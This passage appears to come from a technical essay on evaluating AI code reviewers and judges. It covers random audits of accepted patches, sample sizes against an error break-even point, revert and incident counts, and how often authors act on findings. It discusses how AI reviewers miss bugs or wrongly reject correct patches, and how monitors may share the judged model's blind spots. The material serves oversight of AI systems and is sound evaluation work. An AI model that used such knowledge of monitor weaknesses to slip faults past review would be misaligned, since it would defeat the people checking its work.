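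To find faults that nobody planted, the team audits a random sample of accepted patches. A person, or a reviewer that played no part in the decision, examines them closely. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports one developer's logs, in which a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. One person's logs can't establish a typical rate, but they show that an audit can find many faults in approved changes.

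An audit can be fairly small if it finds no bad patches. With the 10:1 weighting of errors, the break-even point is 9.1% bad patches among those accepted. If a random sample of 39 accepted patches contains no bad ones, the upper end of the 95% interval is just below break-even. If the sample contains one bad patch, it has to include about 60 patches to stay below break-even. This assumes that the auditor finds every fault, which is doubtful if the auditor is a model with the same blind spots as the judges. Auditing only accepted patches misses false rejects, so the team should also sample some rejected patches.

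Reverts and production incidents are easy to count and show real harm. Meta uses them to decide which automated sources RADAR may merge from. Adams and colleagues report that, to qualify, each prewritten prompt for Meta's coding agent needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts, few human rejections and a minimum number of merged patches. Daily limits on each prompt reduce the damage if a good record is misleading.

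Revert counts are a poor measure of the judges themselves. Developers revert RADAR's patches at a third of the rate of other patches, but RADAR accepts only changes that already look low-risk. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the share of the team's merged pull requests that had to be reverted fell by more than 40% from June to September. The number of merged pull requests more than doubled over the same period, so the total number of reverts may still have risen. Revert counts also miss the faults that the team fixes with a new patch instead of a revert.

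Incidents are also too rare to give a quick warning. If one accepted patch in 1,000 causes an incident, a team needs roughly 23,500 accepted patches before a change and another 23,500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled. Many faults never cause an incident. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks implicit rules about how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program that exports a file without its header row doesn't crash, and a month may pass before anyone tries to import the file.

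The share of findings that authors act on helps show whether a reviewer's comments are useful. A sudden fall may mean that the reviewer has started raising false alarms. However, authors may fix a trivial problem because it's easy and ignore a serious one because they don't understand it. A finding can also be true without justifying rejection. Across all the models and settings that Shen and colleagues tested, reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, and in 18 of those cases they had identified a real defect that is also in the official fix. If the author is a coding agent that obeys every comment, the share will be close to 100% whether or not the comments are right. The measure also doesn't count faults that the reviewer missed.
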